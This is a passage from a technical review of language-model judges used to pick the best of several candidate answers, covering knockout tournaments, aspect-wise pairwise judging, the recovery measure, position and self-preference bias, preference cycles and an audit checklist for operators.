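Gemini labelled both solutions correctly in only 59% of the comparisons, and filtering against the answer key removed the rest. This filter tests only the labels, so a judgment that reached the right labels by faulty reasoning could stay in the data. PairJudge RM needs an answer key for training but not for later use.

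### Two labels in a bracket

The bracket pairs only solutions with different final answers. If the judge labels just one of them correct, that one advances. If it labels both correct, one advances at random, and if it labels both incorrect, both are eliminated. The bracket ends early once all remaining solutions have the same answer.

Two different answers to these problems can't both be right, so the judge is wrong whenever it accepts both, and the prompt warns it about this. The judge can remove two wrong solutions at once, which is an advantage over an ordinary knockout that has to advance one of them. But one mistaken verdict can also remove a correct solution that no rival has beaten, and the published algorithm doesn't specify what to return if the judge rejects both of the last two solutions.

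These rules also favour common answers. If 12 of 16 solutions agree, only four of them can have an opponent in the first round, and the other eight advance without a match. The common answer would survive even if it lost all four matches, so the bracket works partly as a majority vote. The early stop and the double eliminations probably explain why the training tournaments averaged 6.4 comparisons, whereas an ordinary bracket of 24 takes 23. The method can't be used unchanged for essays or proofs, because it requires checking whether final answers are the same.

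### Gains over scoring models and over voting

The table gives each method's accuracy with 64 solutions per problem. Olympiad Bench is a set of competition problems. The column for scoring models gives the accuracy of the best of eight reward models in each row, which an operator could choose only with hindsight.

| Benchmark | Model that wrote the solutions | Single solution | Best scoring model | Majority vote | PairJudge RM |
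|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.0% | 56.2% | 58.8% | 65.6% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 80.4% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-70B | 59.2% | 67.6% | 73.6% | 77.4% |
| Olympiad Bench | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.3% | 20.1% | 23.3% | 25.5% |
| Olympiad Bench | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 41.0% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Olympiad Bench | Llama-3.1-70B | 25.9% | 32.4% | 36.7% | 37.8% |

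PairJudge RM beat the strongest scoring model by an average of 6.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.9 on Olympiad Bench across pools of 16, 32 and 64 outputs. Majority voting, which needs no judge, also beat every scoring model on average. PairJudge RM led voting by 3.6 points on MATH-500 and 1.1 on Olympiad Bench, where voting did better in two of the nine combinations of model and pool size.

The gains over scoring came mostly on harder problems. Liu and colleagues sorted the MATH-500 problems into quarters by the share of wrong solutions in the pool. With solutions from Llama-3.1-70B, PairJudge RM picked a correct solution for 89% of the second-hardest quarter and 22% of the hardest, compared with 62% and 14% for the better of two scoring models.

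Giving a judge two solutions together doesn't guarantee good results. One of the eight reward models also took pairs as input, but it produced scores without written reasoning and had the lowest average on MATH-500. The reward models were also trained on different data from PairJudge RM, so their results don't isolate the effect of comparison.

For a fairer test, Liu and colleagues trained two new judges on the same questions and solutions, one that labelled solutions in pairs and one that labelled them singly. On MATH-500, with 64 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, the pairwise judge reached 79.2%. Taking a majority vote over the solutions that the single-solution judge accepted reached 78.6%, three problems fewer out of 500. Picking the solution that the single-solution judge was most confident in reached 76.4%. Its confidence was erratic. For example, on a problem about the perimeter of a hexagon,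 it gave two nearly identical correct solutions probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.9999 of being correct.

A trained judge may also become less accurate as the models it judges improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained pairwise judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On mathematics, every combination of base model and training method lost accuracy, and retraining on the stronger models' answers improved it. The judges also did worse on questions that weren't in their training data. One of the weaker models was Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote all the solutions in PairJudge RM's training data. PairJudge RM had its largest lead over voting on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions. This is consistent with the loss of accuracy on stronger models' answers, but Llama-3.1-8B also left the most room for improvement.

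### Five criteria for each match

*Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) proposes dividing the judge's task by aspect. Each judge is an existing model prompted to check one property of a candidate, such as its logic or arithmetic, and then approve or reject the candidate. The candidate with the most approvals wins. In Guan and Du's Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments, each judge still checks one aspect but compares two candidates.

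Five judges decide each match. For mathematics, they compare the handling of units, overall clarity and completeness, mistakes, domain knowledge, and edge cases. For chess, logic and factual accuracy replace units and edge cases. For Humanity's Last Exam, the judges use the chess criteria but replace clarity with the sophistication of the approach. Some of these criteria are only loosely related to correctness, and a fluent wrong answer could easily win on clarity.

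Each judge compares the two candidates in both orders, and a coin toss decides its vote if the two results differ. A judge may also state no preference, which counts for neither candidate. The candidate with more votes advances, and another coin toss settles ties. In one geometry problem, three judges preferred the correct solution, the edge-case judge preferred a wrong one, and the units judge abstained, so the correct solution advanced by three votes to one.

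Random votes can make a correct solution lose when abstentions would have let it win. Suppose two judges consistently prefer the correct solution and the other three change their choice when the order of the solutions is swapped. If those three abstain, the correct solution wins 2–0. If each votes by coin toss instead, it loses whenever all three vote against it, which happens one time in eight.

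### Results with eight candidates

Guan and Du sampled eight candidates per problem, so each bracket had seven matches and took 70 judge calls. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the candidates from Gemini-3.1-Pro, and GPT-5-mini judged those from GPT-5.2. The table compares the tournament with majority voting, a reward model and separate approval by the same five judges. Scores are percentages of problems answered correctly, except in the last two rows.

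| Task (number of problems) | Generator | Majority vote | Reward model | Separate approval | Aspect tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Invitational (150) | GPT-5.2 | 66.00 | 68.00 | 78.00 | 82.67 |
| American Invitational (150) | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 96.67 | 97.33 | 96.67 | 98.00 |
| Harvard-MIT Tournament (93) | GPT-5.2 | 26.88 | 30.11 | 36.56 | 39.78 |
| Harvard-MIT Tournament (93) | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50.54 | 50.54 | 50.54 | 54.84 |
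| Humanity's Last Exam (300) | GPT-5.2 | 12.00 | 11.67 | 12.67 | 15.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (300) | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 48.00 | 43.33 | 46.33 | 49.67 |
| Chess legality (300) | GPT-5.2 | 52.67 | 58.33 | 62.00 | 70.00 |
| Chess legality (300) | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.00 | 98.00 | 97.33 | 98.67 |
| Best chess move, in pawns (300) | GPT-5.2 | 1.866 | 1.666 | 1.856 | 1.982 |
| Best chess move, in pawns (300) | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.031 | 0.107 | 0.056 | 0.166 |

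The tournament came first in nine of the ten rows, and on all five tasks with a third generator, Qwen3-8B. Some leads are small. Guan and Du resampled the problems to estimate the uncertainty, and the tournament's lead over separate approval was clearly above zero in seven of the ten rows, all except the two Harvard-MIT rows and Gemini-3.1-Pro on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

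On chess legality, majority voting with GPT-5.2 got 52.67% of problems right, compared with 57.33% for a single sample, a difference of about 14 problems. One possible cause is that the samples share mistakes. Another is that a piece often has several legal destinations, so correct answers can split the vote. If five of eight samples name legal squares but split 2–2–1, and the other three all name the same illegal square, the illegal move wins. A judge that compares the moves doesn't need the correct answers to match.

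The scores for the best chess move are harder to interpret. The chess engine Stockfish rated each position after the chosen move in pawns, from White's point of view. Qwen3-8B scored between 0.577 and 1.221, higher than Gemini-3.1-Pro with every method. Yet Qwen3-8B got at most 16% of the chess-legality problems right, while Gemini-3.1-Pro got at least 97%. The scoring rules may be partly responsible. A forced mate counts as 100 pawns, so one such position changes the average by 0.33. An illegal move scores zero, which is higher than the score for a legal move that leaves White behind. Guan and Du expect the method to help most on open-ended tasks, but choosing the best chess move is the only such task they tested.

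### One generic judge against five criteria

To find out what the criteria contribute, Guan and Du ran the same bracket with a generic judge that was asked only which solution was better. The judge gave one verdict per match in one version and five in the other, so that the second version used as many calls as the aspect tournament. Both versions showed the judge each pair of solutions in both orders.

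| Task | GPT-5.2: one generic verdict | GPT-5.2: five generic verdicts | GPT-5.2: five criteria | Gemini: one generic verdict | Gemini: five generic verdicts | Gemini: five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Invitational | 66.67 | 69.33 | 82.67 | 94.67 | 95.33 | 98.00 |
| Harvard-MIT Tournament | 27.96 | 31.18 | 39.78 | 47.31 | 49.46 | 54.84 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.33 | 11.00 | 15.00 | 42.67 | 43.33 | 49.67 |
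| Chess legality | 59.33 | 61.67 | 70.00 | 96.00 | 96.67 | 98.67 |
| Best chess move | 1.314 | 1.519 | 1.982 | 0.051 | 0.093 | 0.166 |

On the American Invitational problems with GPT-5.2, adding four generic verdicts raised the number of problems solved by four out of 150. Using five different criteria instead, with the same number of calls, raised it by another 20. We would expect this pattern if the judge's errors persist when the same generic question is repeated.

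The generic judge also did surprisingly poorly at choosing the best chess move. With a single generic verdict per match, the chosen moves averaged 1.314 pawns, while a random sample from GPT-5.2 averaged 1.378. The difference totals about 19 pawns over 300 positions, less than the value of one forced mate, so it isn't firm evidence that the judge preferred bad moves. But it does show that a seven-match bracket can do no better than a random sample.

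Kwok and colleagues tested a similar idea and found a smaller benefit. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared attempts at command-line tasks on three criteria: whether an attempt met the specification, whether its output had the right form, and whether its logs were free of errors. Pairwise accuracy was 75.2% to 76.4% with a single criterion and 78.3% with all three. In a separate test, repeating the evaluation 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%.

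An improvement of that size is too small to explain Guan and Du's result. If a quarter of eight candidates are correct, raising pairwise accuracy from 75% to 78% raises the success rate given by the knockout recursion from 58% to 62%, but the gain on the American Invitational problems was 13 points. Either their five criteria must have improved each match much more, or the generic prompt was an unusually weak baseline. The criterion prompts all told the judge to think out loud, so if the generic prompt did not, part of the gap comes from written reasoning. Five calls with the best single criterion would have been a stricter control than five calls with the generic prompt.

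Guan and Du removed criteria one at a time, and accuracy rose with the number of criteria on all five tasks. An operator can also add criteria to suit a preference. When Guan and Du added a judge for conciseness and gave its vote three times the normal weight, the chosen solutions to the American Invitational problems became 13% shorter with Gemini-3.1-Pro and 16% shorter with GPT-5.2. The number of correct answers never fell by more than three on either mathematics task at any weight they tried.

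### Accuracy in single matches and in whole brackets

The next table shows how often the vote of five judges preferred a correct candidate over an incorrect one. The other columns give results for pools of 16 candidates, calculated from the published percentages.

| Task | Generator | Pairwise accuracy | Correct choice | Selection failure | No correct candidate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
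| American Invitational | GPT-5.2 | 85.6% | 128 | 2 | 20 | 98.5% |
| American Invitational | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 89.5% | 149 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Harvard-MIT Tournament | GPT-5.2 | 82.9% | 39 | 1 | 53 | 97.5% |
| Harvard-MIT Tournament | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 85.2% | 55 | 6 | 32 | 90.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 46 | 38 | 216 | 54.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 83.7% | 156 | 41 | 103 | 79.2% |
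| Chess legality | GPT-5.2 | 87.9% | 217 | 26 | 57 | 89.3% |
| Chess legality | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 92.3% | 299 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

With GPT-5.2, pairwise accuracy was only 4.5 points lower on Humanity's Last Exam than on the Harvard-MIT problems, but the selection rate was 43 points lower. The number of correct candidates in each pool could explain most of the drop in selection rate. At the 78.4% pairwise accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a lone correct candidate wins all four of its matches 38% of the time. If the pool has two correct candidates, one of them wins the bracket 59% of the time. The observed selection rate of 55% fits pools with one or two correct candidates. On the Harvard-MIT problems, a lone correct candidate would win only 47% of the time, but the selection rate was about 98%, so most of the 40 pools that contained a correct candidate probably contained several.

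The judges showed a clear position bias. GPT-5-mini chose the first of two GPT-5.2 solutions only 32% to 36% of the time, depending on the task. A judge that prefers the same solution in both orders picks the first one in exactly half of its calls. If GPT-5-mini always stated a preference, it therefore changed its choice in at least 28% to 36% of pairs, and a coin toss decided each of those votes. Many of these pairs probably contained two equally good solutions, for which a random vote does no harm.

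The direction of the bias also changed with the material, so a fixed adjustment can't correct for it. On Qwen3-8B's solutions to the Harvard-MIT problems, the same judge chose the first solution 68% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was closer to even, choosing the first solution 43% to 49% of the time.

Individual judges had transitive preferences on 89% to 98% of triples, but a majority vote can produce a cycle even if every judge is consistent. If three judges rank the candidates A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The figures for individual judges therefore don't measure how often the match results form cycles.

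### Measured effects of seeding and format

Guan and Du repeated each tournament with five random seedings of the same eight candidates. The table gives the average and range, and includes separate approval for comparison.

| Task | GPT-5.2: five seedings | GPT-5.2: separate approval | Gemini: five seedings | Gemini: separate approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Invitational | 82.68 (80.67–84.00) | 78.00 | 98.13 (97.33–99.33) | 96.67 |
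| Harvard-MIT Tournament | 38.06 (36.56–40.86) | 36.56 | 55.26 (53.76–58.06) | 50.54 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.33 (14.33–16.00) | 12.67 | 49.80 (49.00–50.33) | 46.33 |
| Chess legality | 70.60 (68.67–71.33) | 62.00 | 98.27 (98.00–99.00) | 97.33 |
| Best chess move | 2.048 (1.982–2.104) | 1.856 | 0.171 (0.133–0.206) | 0.056 |

The worst seeding did at least as well as separate approval in every case, so lucky seeding doesn't explain the tournament's lead. But on the Harvard-MIT problems with GPT-5.2, the average lead over separate approval was only 1.5 points, less than half the lead in the main results.

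The format mattered more than the seeding. These are the results for GPT-5.2 on the 300 chess-legality problems, again with eight candidates:

| Procedure | Matches | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single random candidate | 0 | 172 | 57.33% |
| Single elimination | 7 | 210 | 70.00% |
| Swiss, three rounds | 12 | 211 | 70.33% |
| Double elimination | 14–15 | 217 | 72.33% |
| Copeland winner of a full round robin | 28 | 227 | 75.67% |
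| Perfect selection | – | 240 | 80.00% |

Single elimination achieved 56% of the possible gain over a random candidate, and the Copeland winner from the round robin achieved 81%. The gap of 17 problems is well outside the range of the five seedings. Guan and Du conclude that single elimination captures most of the information in the full set of comparisons, but an operator who can run four times as many matches would have a good reason to use the round robin on this task.

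For choosing the best chess move, single elimination did best with GPT-5.2 as the generator, and double elimination did best with Gemini-3.1-Pro. Guan and Du ran the round robin only on chess legality.

### Weaker judges and stronger generators

In the main experiments with GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, the judges were smaller models than the generators. Guan and Du conclude that a weaker model can reliably tell which of two solutions is better, even when it would struggle to decide whether either is correct. This would make selection much cheaper, because people could use less expensive models to check the work of more expensive ones.

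Their strongest evidence comes from GPT-5-mini. When it judged its own solutions to the American Invitational problems, the tournament reached 64.67% accuracy. When it judged GPT-5.2's solutions, the tournament reached 82.67%, compared with 66% for a majority vote over the same candidates. That is 25 more correct answers than voting produced.

The evidence from Gemini 2.5 Flash is weaker. On Humanity's Last Exam, the tournament with eight candidates solved only five more problems out of 300 than a majority vote, which uses no judge. Flash did pick a correct answer in 79% of the Gemini-3.1-Pro pools that contained one, even though a majority vote over its own answers was right only 8% of the time.

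Earlier results were also mixed. Lifshitz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash to approve or reject candidates from larger models. Choosing by approvals beat majority voting on all four benchmarks when Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the candidates. When GPT-4o wrote them, choosing by approvals tied with majority voting on one benchmark and lost on the other three.

Better generators can make a judge's task harder. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as both generators and judges of single solutions. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The stronger models made fewer obvious errors, such as self-contradictions, and often reasoned consistently from an early mistake in a well-organised argument. Neither GPT-4o nor a small judge helped much on solutions from strong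 generators, so the small judge was nearly as useful there.

That study tested approving solutions separately, so it doesn't rule out Guan and Du's claim that comparison is easier. The circular-arrangement problem described earlier supports their claim. But a strong generator may make the same mistake in several samples, and comparing two of those samples wouldn't reveal it.

Guan and Du used judges from the same families as their two stronger generators, and note that they didn't test swapping the judges. Their only test across families used GPT-5-mini to judge Qwen3-8B, the weakest of their three generators, so it provides little evidence about weak judges. Kwok and colleagues supply part of the missing evidence. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, which raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. Coverage for those attempts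 was 92.1%, so the judge achieved 38% of the possible gain. If the benchmark had 89 tasks, which fits these percentages, the gain was about three tasks.

On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, the same judge chose among one attempt each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The chosen attempts fixed 78.2% of the bugs, seven more bugs than Claude Opus 4.5 fixed alone. These tasks also have hidden tests, and neither research team tried weak judges on essays or long reports, which have no such check.

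Comparing outputs takes up to about four times as much input text as approving them separately, which reduces the saving from a cheaper judge. Guan and Du didn't give separate approval the same budget. Five yes-or-no votes can produce only six different totals, so ties are likely. Repeating the approvals might have broken some of these ties, as repeated grading did for proofs.

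## Measuring whether a judge can select

Developers usually test a judge on a large set of answers that people have already rated, and report how closely the judge's ratings match theirs. To select an answer, the judge must tell apart several answers to the same prompt, which is a narrower skill. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested one judge both ways and found that the usual test made it look much more useful than it was.

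Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. Landesberg took the quality scores that came with the dataset as given and used them as the reference. Across all answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. The correlation fell to 0.27 when each prompt's average was subtracted from both sets of scores.

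The two figures differ because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Differences within prompts therefore contribute only 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the overall correlation, and the other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts got better answers. If GPT-5 had given all four answers its average score for the prompt, the overall correlation, which is the usual test, would have risen slightly to about 0.48, even though those scores would be useless for choosing among the answers.

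A similar gap appears when judges rank whole models. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on English conversations with 20 strong models. The judges' rankings of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.67 to 0.78, but on single comparisons their agreement with people was only 0.11 to 0.17 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People also disagree on these comparisons, and the researchers' own kappa was only about 0.2 when they relabelled 200 of them.

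Rankings of models average over many prompts, which hides a judge's mistakes on individual ones. If a judge prefers the better model's answer 55% of the time, it will put two models in the right order about 99.9% of the time after 1,000 independent prompts. But an operator who uses that judge to choose between the two models' answers to a single prompt will get the better model's answer only 55% of the time.

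### The recovery measure

Landesberg's main measure, called recovery, is the share of the possible gain over a random pick that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's average − random average) / (best possible average − random average).

Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.7425, so always picking the best answer would gain 0.1575. Recovery is the share of that gain a judge achieves. A judge that gives all four answers the same score has a recovery of zero. A judge that ties the best two above the others averages 0.80, a recovery of 0.0575/0.1575 = 37%. A judge that always picks the second-best answer has a recovery of −27%, although it ranks that answer correctly against two of its three rivals.

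GPT-5's recovery on the 5,000 prompts was 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, not much more than the 25% expected by chance.

In an idealised case, recovery equals the correlation between scores and quality within prompts. If both follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, an answer that scores x standard deviations above average has an expected quality ρx standard deviations above average. The highest score and the highest quality in a pool are, on average, the same number of standard deviations above the mean. Picking the top-scoring answer therefore achieves an expected share ρ of the possible gain, whatever the pool size. This predicts 27% for GPT-5. Landesberg attributes the shortfall mainly to ties, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs.

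The prediction also works fairly well for five other judges, which Landesberg tested on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery depends on the pool as well as the judge. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt's pool, GPT-5's recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2% and its overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, because the judge could easily reject the bad answer. In a small test with four answers from the same model to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini had an overall correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of only 2.2%. The sample is too small for a precise figure, but most operators also choose among answers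 from a single model.

### Pairwise verdicts on tied answers

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly should help if it can tell them apart but its scores are too coarse to show the difference. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairwise verdicts were 78.5% accurate on pairs where separate scores had tied but the reference preferred one answer.

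This was a choice between two answers, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. The gain did not carry over to a full round robin among four answers, where GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% with pairwise verdicts and 26.2% with separate scores, and GPT-5's was 68.6% and 79.8%. The round robin also used at least twice as many tokens. These tests covered only 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5, so they don't establish that pairwise comparison is worse than separate scoring. But the 61.2% can't be used to estimate how a tournament would perform. GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was far higher on the 40 prompts than on the main 5,000, which also suggests that recovery varies a lot with the test.

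Scoring each answer several times can also break ties, but breaking a tie helps only if the new information is related to quality. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, while accuracy rose by only three points.

### One flawed alternative and several

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) describes a benchmark for judges of research agents, language models that search for sources and write long reports. A language model edited copies of records of agents' work, inserting one small flaw into each, such as a repeated search, an invented finding or a citation to the wrong source. In one report, the edit changed "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound. Two annotators checked that each edit introduced the intended flaw and no other major one.

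A judge passes if it gives the original a higher score than the flawed copy, and a tie counts as a failure. A pass rate below 50% therefore doesn't mean that a judge did worse than a coin toss. The best of 14 judges passed on 45.7% of pairs with reasoning flaws, 54.5% with tool-use flaws and 47.5% with flaws in the final report. Qwen3-32B passed on none of the 140 reasoning pairs, probably because it gave both versions the same score in most of them.

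Accuracy fell further when the original had to receive the highest score in a group with four to seven flawed copies. The drop was larger for records of the agents' work than for final reports. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of comparing several long records.

Some drop is unavoidable because the original has to beat every copy to come first. Its chance of coming first therefore can't exceed its chance of beating the copy the judge is least likely to reject. The next table gives the chance of coming first under two simple assumptions. The first is that comparisons are independent, so with pairwise accuracy a and k copies, the chance is a^k. The second is that each candidate gets a single score with normally distributed error. The drop is smaller under the second assumption because a lucky score for the original helps it against every copy.

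| Accuracy on one pair | Four copies, separate comparisons | Four copies, one score each | Seven copies, separate comparisons | Seven copies, one score each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 20% | 1% | 13% |
| 80% | 41% | 56% | 21% | 45% |
| 90% | 66% | 74% | 48% | 65% |

Probability could explain the whole drop in REFLECT. When a judge scores each record separately, adding rivals can't make the scoring harder. If the scores stay the same, the entire drop comes from a record having to outscore every rival.

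How far a judge's selection accuracy falls below its pairwise accuracy depends on how its failures are spread across groups. Suppose a judge prefers the original to a flawed copy in 80% of pairs, and each group has seven copies. It picks the original 80% of the time if it fails on every copy in a fifth of the groups and on none in the rest, but it never picks the original if it fails on at least one copy in every group. For example, if every group contains seven kinds of flaw, a judge that catches six but always misses the seventh has a pairwise accuracy of 86% and never picks the original. Pairwise accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge selects unless the test also covers complete pools.

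REFLECT is stricter than most real tasks in one respect, because every group has only one acceptable choice.

### Choosing among ten answers

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced JETTS, a benchmark that tests judges on the selection task. A model writes ten answers to each problem, one by greedy decoding and nine by random sampling. The judge either compares every pair or rates each answer from 1 to 5. The measure resembles recovery, but its baseline is the greedy answer, not a random one, because an operator can always use the greedy answer without a judge.

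The greedy answer is often a harder baseline to beat than a random sample. Suppose the greedy answer is right on 60% of problems, a random sample on 55%, and at least one of the ten samples on 85%. A judge whose picks are right 58% of the time does better than random selection but worse than the greedy answer, so its recovery is 3/30 = 10% and its score on JETTS is −2/25 = −8%.

The best judge, the 70-billion-parameter Skywork-Critic, achieved 17.7% of the possible gain over greedy decoding, averaged over eight datasets and up to eight generators. The 8-billion-parameter version achieved 3.9%, and four of the ten judges had negative scores. On RewardBench, a popular test of pairwise accuracy, the two Skywork versions differ by only about four points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench understates the difference because it pairs answers from different models, so a judge can often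 use clues such as formatting. Answers from the same model have fewer such clues.

Results also varied by task. The judges helped most with following instructions, but usually did worse than taking the greedy answer when choosing programs. On two mathematics datasets, no judge reliably beat a majority vote. Comparing pairs generally worked better than rating answers separately, partly because some judges gave all ten answers the same high rating. The scores are out of date because the judges and generators are from 2024, but the benchmark's design still measures the right thing.

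### Verdicts that change between runs

A judge's measured accuracy can also depend on which run the researchers report. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tested judges on formal proofs submitted to Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Lean had already verified the proofs, so the judges assessed quality, such as whether a proof made good use of existing results. For each of 218 submissions, a judge separately scored the first version and the version that human reviewers later accepted. Six judges preferred the accepted version 63.5% to 80.8% of the time.

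Rerunning a judge changed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts. Caldwell also tested a change to one part of the system. One run gave a p-value of 0.34, which is no evidence of an effect, and another gave 0.006, which researchers would normally report as a clear effect.

How often a judge changes its verdict between runs helps to separate fresh errors from persistent ones. If a judge is right with the same probability a on every pair, and its errors are independent between runs, two runs disagree on a share 2a(1 − a) of the pairs. That is 32% at an accuracy of 80% and 46% at 64%. If all the errors are persistent, the runs never disagree. A majority vote over several runs should therefore improve a judge that changes its verdicts nearly as often as the formula predicts, but will help little if the judge changes them much less often, as in Chen and colleagues' knockout experiments.

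### Position bias in a bracket

Position bias is still common. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) showed three judges 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order should have reversed the verdict, but did not in 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B.

Random variation between runs can also produce such inconsistencies, so a test needs to run both orders, each more than once. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects for 12 judges on 22 tasks. It concluded that position bias was not due to chance, varied by judge and task, and depended strongly on the difference in quality between the two answers. If judges rely on position mainly when answers are close in quality, the bias will do the most damage in the late rounds of a bracket, where the remaining candidates tend to be similar.

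Suppose a judge picks the first-listed answer in a quarter of pairs, regardless of quality, and is right in 80% of the others. Only one of the 16 candidates is correct. If the software always lists the candidate from the higher place in the bracket first, a correct candidate in the top place has a 0.85⁴ = 52% chance of winning all four matches. In the bottom place, its chance is 0.60⁴ = 13%. Randomising the order in each match gives it a 0.725⁴ = 28% chance from any place. An unbiased judge that is right in 80% of all pairs would give it a 0.80⁴ = 41% chance.

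Randomising the order makes the bracket fair but doesn't restore the lost accuracy. The usual remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and toss a coin when the verdicts conflict, but this also gives 72.5% accuracy per match in this example. The second call is useful mainly because it identifies the pairs the judge can't decide, which the operator can then send to a stronger judge or a person.

### Preference for the judge's own outputs

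*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) raises the possibility that models favour their own answers, but has too little data to confirm it. Lushtaku and colleagues cite later evidence of this preference in both open and closed models. Measuring it requires reference labels, because a judge that often picks its own model's answers may be right to do so. The useful measure compares the judge's accuracy when the wrong answer comes from its own model with its accuracy when the wrong answer comes from another model.

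A judge's uniform preference for one model's writing matters in a mixed pool, but gives no candidate an advantage if that model wrote them all. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time when the wrong answer comes from another model and 55% when it comes from the judge's own model. A lone correct answer by another model would then win four matches in a row 32% of the time if the wrong answers came from other models, but only 9% if they came from the judge's own.

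Using a judge from a different company than the generator removes the judge's direct preference for its own outputs. The judge may still make the same mistakes as the generator, since Kim and colleagues found that different companies' models often choose the same wrong answer. Removing the models' names from the prompt doesn't hide their style.

### Cycles and random errors

Some cycles are a by-product of random errors. Suppose three candidates have a true order and the judge gets each pair right with an independent probability p. The two possible cycles then have a combined probability of

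p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

If a judge picks the better output in each pair with probability p, and its errors are independent, it will form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) in p(1 − p) of triples. This is 16% at p = 0.8 and 9% at p = 0.9. A rate well above p(1 − p) suggests that the judge applies different standards to different pairs. Guan and Du's judges formed cycles in 2% to 11% of triples, and random errors alone could produce rates that high.

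In tasks with right and wrong answers, a cycle can affect whether the final answer is right only if it includes both correct and incorrect candidates. In any such cycle, an incorrect candidate beats a correct one at least once, which also lowers the judge's pairwise accuracy. For essays and plans, where quality is a matter of degree, any cycle makes the choice depend partly on the draw.

The standard remedy is to run a round robin and fit Bradley–Terry ratings. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* did this for 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The resulting ranking correlated with Chatbot Arena's at 0.854 when the fit used the strength of each preference, and at 0.844 when it used only wins and losses. But these ratings combine results from many prompts. With only one prompt, they can't settle a true three-way cycle.

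### An audit before relying on a judge

An operator can check for most of these problems on a sample of labelled pools:

1. Collect pools for typical tasks, with the same generator, settings and pool size as in actual use. Have people label the candidates, or use similar tasks that have an answer key.
2. From each pool that contains both kinds, take one pair with a correct and an incorrect candidate. For essays or plans, take a pair on which two experts independently agree. Pairs from the same pool aren't independent, so extra ones add less information.
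3. Run the judge twice in each order. Changes between identical calls measure random variation, and any additional changes after a swap measure position bias.
4. If the pools are mixed, calculate accuracy separately for wrong answers from the judge's own model and from other models.
5. Run the full selection procedure on the labelled pools, and compare its recovery with that of a majority vote and the greedy answer.

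The number of pairs depends on how small an advantage the operator needs to detect. To tell an accuracy of 0.55 from 0.5 with a 5% chance of passing a judge that is only guessing, and an 80% chance of passing one that is right 55% of the time, the standard formula is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 617.

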